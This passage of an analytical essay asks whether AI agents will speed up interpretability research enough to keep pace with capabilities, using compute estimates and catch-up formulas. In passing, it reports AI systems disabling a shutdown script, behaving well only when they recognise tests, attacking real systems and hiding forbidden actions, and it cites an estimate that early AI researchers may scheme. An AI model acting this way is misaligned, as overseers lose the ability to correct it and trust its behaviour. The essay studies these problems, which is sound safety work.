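Within capabilities research, the argument works best for pre-training. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Other research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pre-training algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Agents limited to small experiments might therefore miss many of the best ideas.

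Research on agent software and efficiency often needs far fewer chips, because much of it uses models that are already trained. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running models efficiently and getting more out of existing ones than with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

Some of these gains could run out quickly. Suppose that a company needs two processes to build a model and their compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A is given by

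1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the processes initially cost the same and agents make one of them ten times more efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1. Overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8, and it cannot more than double unless the other process also improves. This is Amdahl's law applied to the model instead of the project. Some processes also have a natural limit. Code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

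Capabilities research might speed up early in the areas that need few chips, then slow down when pre-training becomes the bottleneck. Interpretability research could then catch up, though it wouldn't have had a head start.

The compute bottleneck could also loosen. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can do more research. But a company may use the saved compute to train a larger model. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research and training in the same proportion, which leaves the number of frontier-sized experiments unchanged. Better algorithms would therefore help a team whose experiments stay the same size, but might not help one that has to test its ideas at frontier scale.

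### How much compute does interpretability need?

The patching experiment on GPT-2 small took about 54 trillion operations. On a model with a trillion weights and 10,000 attention heads, the same experiment would need a million patched passes and

10⁶ passes × 15 tokens × 2 × 10¹² operations = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is more than half a million times as many, or about 21 hours' work for one chip doing 400 trillion operations a second, though in practice a model that large has to be spread over several chips. But training the model on 20 trillion tokens, at six operations per weight per token, would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, four million times as many as the patching experiment. Interpretability therefore keeps a large compute advantage when a researcher only has to run a finished model.

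Newer interpretability methods can need far more compute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. They did this for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and in that model's pre-release audit, the descriptions helped reveal cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training two copies of a leading model is well beyond what most academic groups can afford, and impossible for anyone without its weights.

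Methods that look inside a model can be expensive even for a large AI company. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. These methods were expensive to apply to a model of that size, so the researchers began by reading Gemini's written reasoning. It suggested that Gemini was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers said in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they never needed the expensive methods.

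Agents outside the leading companies could do a lot of research on open models. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code for the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers, and demonstrated it on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Results from models like this might not apply to a much larger closed model, and checking would require access to that model.

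The compute argument is strongest for small models, but the DeepMind researchers are wary of relying on them. They think toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small differ so much from leading models that a project can easily end up explaining quirks that don't generalise. They still see room for good projects on small models, but expect a stronger justification for them. If they are right, some of the interpretability research that agents could speed up most is also the least likely to help with the models people are worried about.

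### Who pays for the agents?

AI companies have a reason to pay for automated capabilities research, since better and cheaper models bring in customers. They also sell the coding agents that make this automation possible. Interpretability researchers can use the same agents, so they benefit from large investments made for other purposes. But interpretability also needs separate funding for work that only it requires, such as tests on models with planted goals and reviewers who can tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

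The agents also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't publish the starting share, so the current share may still be small. But as agents replace human labour, a field with few human researchers will increasingly depend on how many chips its company lets it use. Even a field whose experiments need little compute could run short of compute for agents.

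No leading AI company appears to publish how it divides compute or staff between safety and capabilities, and the available figures are totals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Estimates of staff numbers at the leading companies usually don't separate researchers from other employees, let alone safety researchers from other researchers. Chan and colleagues say companies could track their distribution of compute fairly easily and report it to governments in confidence.

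Even a small share would buy a lot of research. One percent of Anthropic's spending in that quarter is about $100 million. The agents in Anthropic's safety experiment cost about $4 an hour, so $100 million would pay for 25 million hours at that rate, as much as 50,000 people would work full-time in three months. Those agents trained small models, and work on Claude itself would cost more. But a large company could probably still pay for far more automated interpretability research than its researchers could check.

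Commercial interest in interpretability is growing. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. If interpretability helps companies build better products, they will have more reason to automate it, but capabilities research will also benefit.

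### Two teams change direction

DeepMind and Anthropic have moved their interpretability teams away from trying to understand models completely. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at DeepMind announced their team's change in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* on 1 December 2025. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model.

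Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with smaller reconstruction errors, but couldn't say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for unexpected discoveries, but has given them lower priority.

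They cite work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic as an example of what they want. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations linked to this awareness, and subtracting it raised the misbehaviour rate to about 8%. The team used ordinary steering, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

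Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing what models think. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

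These changes probably make companies more likely to pay to automate the nearer-term kind of interpretability. A company has a pressing reason to explain why its model attacked someone, and a proxy task gives agents a result to work towards. The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and agents could presumably shorten that considerably. Lindsey's team is a partial exception. According to the DeepMind researchers, Lindsey finds proxy tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not especially helpful during the research. This suggests that agents with only a score to follow might miss some of what the team does best.

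Full reverse-engineering has lost some of its best-funded supporters at a time when agents could take over much of the labour. Agents might make it practical again if they can do in a week the circuit tracing that takes people years by hand, although labour doesn't seem to have been the main problem at DeepMind. With a thousand agents in 2024, the team would have reduced its reconstruction errors much sooner but still not have known how much the reductions mattered.

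The DeepMind researchers don't think ambitious work should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. One commenter on their announcement objected that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, so choosing projects by expected impact may steer researchers away from such breakthroughs. The team partly agrees and wants some researchers in the field to keep following their curiosity. A company could support that with a small part of its compute, but it would have less to show for the spending in the next 18 months.

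The nearer-term work also depends more on the newest models. A researcher can look for general principles in a small open model, but to explain why Claude attacked a real system, someone has to study Claude. That takes access to its weights and a share of the chips that Anthropic also needs for training and customers. The compute argument is therefore weaker for the interpretability work that companies now have most reason to automate.

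## If both fields speed up together, does interpretability keep up?

AI may well speed up interpretability and capabilities research by about the same factor. That would be fine if the two fields had started at the same point, but Amodei describes AI as a whole as "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and advancing very quickly.

Let I be the number of years that researchers would need, at today's pace, to understand models well enough to tell whether a dangerous one is safe to use. Let C be the number of years, also at today's pace, until someone builds a model that dangerous. If AI makes the two fields s_I and s_C times faster, adequate interpretability takes I/s_I years and the dangerous model takes C/s_C years. Interpretability arrives first if

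I/s_I < C/s_C, or equivalently s_I/s_C > I/C

Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace interpretability needs 20 years and capabilities research needs 4 years to produce a dangerous model. If both fields become ten times faster, interpretability takes 2 years and the dangerous model takes about five months, so the model still arrives first. Interpretability would finish first only if its speed-up were more than five times that of capabilities research.

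If both fields sped up tenfold, the delay would shrink from 16 years to 1.6, but models would still advance by 16 years' worth of progress at today's pace before interpretability was ready. Anything that still moves at human speed, such as legislation, would have a tenth of the time to adjust.

| Scenario | Interpretability is ready | Dangerous model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20 years | 4 years |
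| Both 10 times faster | 2 years | 4.8 months |
| Interpretability 6.9 times faster, capabilities 1.9 times | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Interpretability 60 times faster, capabilities 10 times | 4 months | 4.8 months |
| Both 10 times faster, but interpretability needs only 3 years' work | 3.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Both 10 times faster, but capabilities two years later | 2 years | 2.2 years |

Even the compute advantage in the earlier Amdahl's law example isn't enough here, because the speed-ups of 6.9 and 1.9 differ by a factor of only 3.6.

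A head start can make up for a smaller ratio. If capabilities research speeds up h years after interpretability does, the dangerous model arrives after

h + (C − h)/s_C

years. With tenfold speed-ups, interpretability arrives first if h is more than about 21 months.

The result depends mostly on I, which is uncertain because nobody knows how much understanding is enough. Someone who thinks a reliable lie detector would be enough, and is three years away, has little reason to worry about equal speed-ups. Amodei's 2025 estimates (five to ten years for interpretability, one or two for extremely capable AI) are more worrying, since they imply an I/C between 2.5 and 10. He presumably assumed some help from AI, so these aren't quite estimates at a fixed pace.

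A shortage of chips could still produce a large enough difference between the two fields' speed-ups. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress without hitting a compute bottleneck. In his view this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but one could still appear later. If a bottleneck limited capabilities research to a threefold speed-up, interpretability would need a speed-up of more than fifteenfold.

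### When could agents invent interpretability methods?

The 2025 case study that proposed rewarding interpretability methods for their usefulness also estimated when AI could automate open-ended interpretability, meaning the development of whole new approaches. Its author thought AI would need time horizons of 40 to 1,000 hours to do this. Assuming that horizons double every 100 to 250 days, the author expected automation between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence.

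Horizons are now growing near the fast end of that range. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours on 20 November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, the time until agents reach a horizon of H hours is

months = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

which gives two months for 40 hours and almost 19 months for 1,000 hours. Agents would pass through the whole range between January 2027 and June 2028. Other reasonable assumptions give quite different dates:

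| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours | Reaches 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | January 2027 | June 2028 |
| 19 hours | 3.6 months | March 2027 | August 2028 |
| 27 hours | 250 days | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| 2.5 hours | 3.6 months | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 2.5 hours | 250 days | August 2029 | October 2032 |

The 19-hour figure allows for errors in estimates of how long tasks take people. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting such errors for an older set of tasks might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

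The 2.5-hour figure is roughly the task length at which agents inside OpenAI succeed half the time. A slow doubling time may also be more realistic there, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80%-success horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

Even short extrapolations are hard to judge. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The forecast now looks close to METR's figure of 27 hours, but METR used harder tasks for that measurement, so Cotra may have been right to doubt the forecast.

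A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly software. METR (2026) warned that time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. If interpretability horizons were also that much shorter, agents would reach each horizon 19 to 24 months later than in software. The true lag is probably smaller, since interpretability agents spend much of their time writing code. But deciding whether an explanation is right isn't a coding task, and nobody seems to have measured a time horizon for it.

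The required horizon is just as uncertain. The case study's author suggests that if agents can do parts of a project in parallel, only the longest chain of dependent steps may count. A 1,000-hour project might then need a horizon of only 100 hours, which would bring the date forward by a year.

Whenever these agents arrive, they will give interpretability no lead, because capabilities researchers will have them too. OpenAI says its planned automated researcher could also work on safety or alignment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. On that forecast, AI would take over capabilities research in the same period that it might become able to invent interpretability methods.

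Agents with much shorter horizons can already speed up capabilities research, so that research may have been moving quickly for some time before the wait for 1,000-hour agents ends.

### Does interpretability have to get ahead?

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI they can control to make the next level of AI safe, then use that AI to do the same for the level after it. The aim is to keep the most capable models within the range developers know how to make safe. Safety research can do this by outpacing the capabilities loop or by helping people restrain it.

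Restraint changes the condition. If a company pauses capabilities research for P years, interpretability arrives first when

I/s_I < C/s_C + P

In the illustration, a pause of a little over 1.6 years would be enough if both fields moved ten times faster. With no speed-up, the pause would have to last more than 16 years. This is why Carlsmith thinks a limited capacity to pause may do the most good if used in what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI can greatly improve safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people take.

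Interpretability could also make a pause more likely. Convincing evidence that one model is scheming might persuade a company to stop, even if researchers are years from understanding models in general.

The sweet spot may not exist, or capabilities research may pass through it too quickly. In the illustration, less than five months separate the tenfold speed-up from the dangerous model. Carlsmith concedes that people have good reason to distrust anyone who advances quickly while promising to slow down at the last moment. A commenter on his essay adds that each developer has its own most capable model and its own ability to make models safe, so one careful company's pause wouldn't protect anyone from a careless rival.

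One critic argues that safety research doesn't have a feedback loop in the same sense as capabilities research. This seems largely right for interpretability. Better capabilities research directly produces better AI researchers, but explaining a model doesn't by itself make any agent more able. Interpretability gets most of its extra labour from advances in capabilities. It can give companies a reason to trust stronger agents with more of the work, but this helps only if companies would otherwise have held those agents back.

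Another hope is that a model people already trust could examine a stronger one before anyone relies on it. The weaker model would have the advantage of full access to the stronger one's activations. But researchers have mostly tested strong models studying weaker ones, as when GPT-4 labelled neurons in GPT-2.

The time human review takes could also be a problem. If a company now releases a model every six months, a tenfold speed-up would mean a new one every 18 days. Agents that worked ten times faster could do as much analysis of each model as before, but a two-week human review would take up most of those 18 days.

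Some people reply that safety research doesn't need an overall lead, just enough progress at each step to make the next one safe. This works only if the early steps need much less than an equal share of the interpretability work, and AI can do most of the rest later. If the four years of capabilities progress consist of eight half-year steps, each step would need 2.5 of the 20 years of interpretability work under an equal split.

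One defender of this view imagines AI researchers that match top human experts and reliably do what their company wants. If they supplied 3 million years of labour annually and spent a fifth of it on safety, in two months they would do about as much safety research as 10,000 experts in eight years. The defender thinks things would probably go well from there, even with the other four-fifths going to capabilities.

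This assumes that the first such researchers are trustworthy, but the same person puts the chance that they would scheme by default at about 40%. So interpretability would matter most just before this point, for checking those first systems. That is a smaller job than explaining every model that follows. The estimate also leaves little computing power for each year of labour. Theoretical research might be possible with that little, but experiments on large models might not.

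### Findings that help both fields

Interpretability can also speed up capabilities research, because someone who knows how a model works is better placed to improve it. A general discovery about neural networks might help capabilities first, since more people are looking for capabilities improvements and these may be easier to find than solutions to alignment.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives an example from December 2022, when researchers drew on Anthropic's interpretability research in proposing H3, a language model design. H3 replaces attention with state space models, which carry information forward through a text without comparing every token with every other. The Anthropic research was on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it.

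With attention, the computation for a text of n tokens grows in proportion to n². With H3's design, it grows in proportion to n log n. For 100,000 tokens,

n² / (n log₂ n) = 10¹⁰ / (1.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 6,000

The real saving is much smaller, because this calculation ignores the resources each step uses and the rest of the model. Still, handling longer texts is a clear capabilities gain, and the Anthropic researchers hadn't set out to produce one.

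It's much harder to show that interpretability has sped up the field as a whole. In 2023, one commenter on the case argued that no such advance had contributed to state-of-the-art models, because most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping at larger scale. Developers have since released models that combine attention with state space layers, but they might have arrived at these designs without knowing about induction heads.

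Another commenter questioned whether spillover has to favour capabilities. A new method may add little if capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, but it could matter a great deal to alignment researchers if they have almost none that work.

The balance may also change as interpretability improves. One alignment researcher who supports the field thinks it was not close to discoveries that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expects researchers to make some before they understand models well enough to make them safe, and thinks they will have to keep their work private by then. In the catch-up condition, spillover that makes capabilities research 10% faster raises the ratio interpretability needs from 5 to 5.5. A discovery that doubled the pace of capabilities research would raise it to 10.

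Researchers could reduce the spillover by choosing narrower questions. A method for identifying a model's goals has fewer obvious uses in training better models than a general theory of how models learn does. But narrow projects may miss problems nobody thought to look for.

### Explaining a model that keeps changing

The condition so far treats I as fixed, as if researchers had one model to explain. In practice each new model can add to the work. Let W be the interpretability work outstanding today, and let r be the amount that each year's worth of capabilities progress adds, both measured in years at today's pace. Researchers catch up after

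t = W / (s_I − r × s_C)

years. If r × s_C is as large as s_I, they never do.

If both fields speed up equally, interpretability researchers catch up only if r is below 1. Suppose W is 4 and both fields are ten times faster. Researchers then catch up in about ten months if r is 0.5, and in four years if r is 0.9. If r is exactly 1, they stay equally far behind, and if it is higher, they keep falling further behind.

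For routine work, such as training and labelling a new sparse autoencoder, r is probably low. But some changes to models make old methods less useful. For example, a model built mostly from state space layers has few attention heads to patch, and models that recognise tests or stop writing out their reasoning are harder to study. AI could speed up capabilities research partly by finding new designs more often, which would raise r while leaving interpretability researchers less time to adapt to each design.

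### What could give interpretability an advantage?

The forecaster who ranked ten areas of AI research suggests that companies give safety researchers early access to new models. For example, a company could use each new model only for safety research in its first month. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is. If the old model makes research eight times faster and the new one ten times, capabilities researchers who wait a month miss out on work that would take two months at today's pace. With the new model, they can do that work in about six days.

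Giving interpretability researchers early access to a new model would matter much more after a big jump in ability. It would speed up capabilities research only through what those researchers discovered. But they would be relying on the newest model, which people understand least, to study whether such models are safe.

A company could also reserve a share of its compute for automated safety research. This takes resources away from capabilities research, so again the safety research could help capabilities only through its findings. Reserving compute matters because agents are expensive. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, or almost $6 million over 250 working days. Few interpretability teams outside the leading companies could afford that for even one person.

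If interpretability now gets 2% of a company's research compute, raising its share to 10% would make it at most five times faster, and only if its pace rises in proportion to its share. If human checking takes up half the time spent on each project, extra compute can't double the pace.

Better benchmarks would meet a more basic need by helping agents tell whether an explanation is right, but they also carry a greater risk of spillover into capabilities research. Developers could train models on them, and a model that learned to design good experiments and avoid misreading the results would be better at capabilities research too. Some benchmarks are less risky than others. For example, a benchmark for finding planted goals carries less risk than one for predicting which training examples will help a model. Tools that help agents run interpretability experiments carry the same risk if they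 can run any machine-learning experiment. The forecaster accepts the risk from these tools because they expect the tools to help safety research much more than capabilities research.

People could write detailed research proposals now, without a company's permission or much compute. If these set out the questions, experiments and standards of evidence, agents would have less to invent later. A proposal for detecting hidden goals would be of little use to capabilities researchers, although they could write their own.

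Human ideas didn't improve the agents' results in Anthropic's safety experiment, but those agents could use benchmark scores to see which ideas worked. Where no good score exists, as in much of interpretability, a proposal's explanation of what would count as a convincing result might be more useful than its idea.
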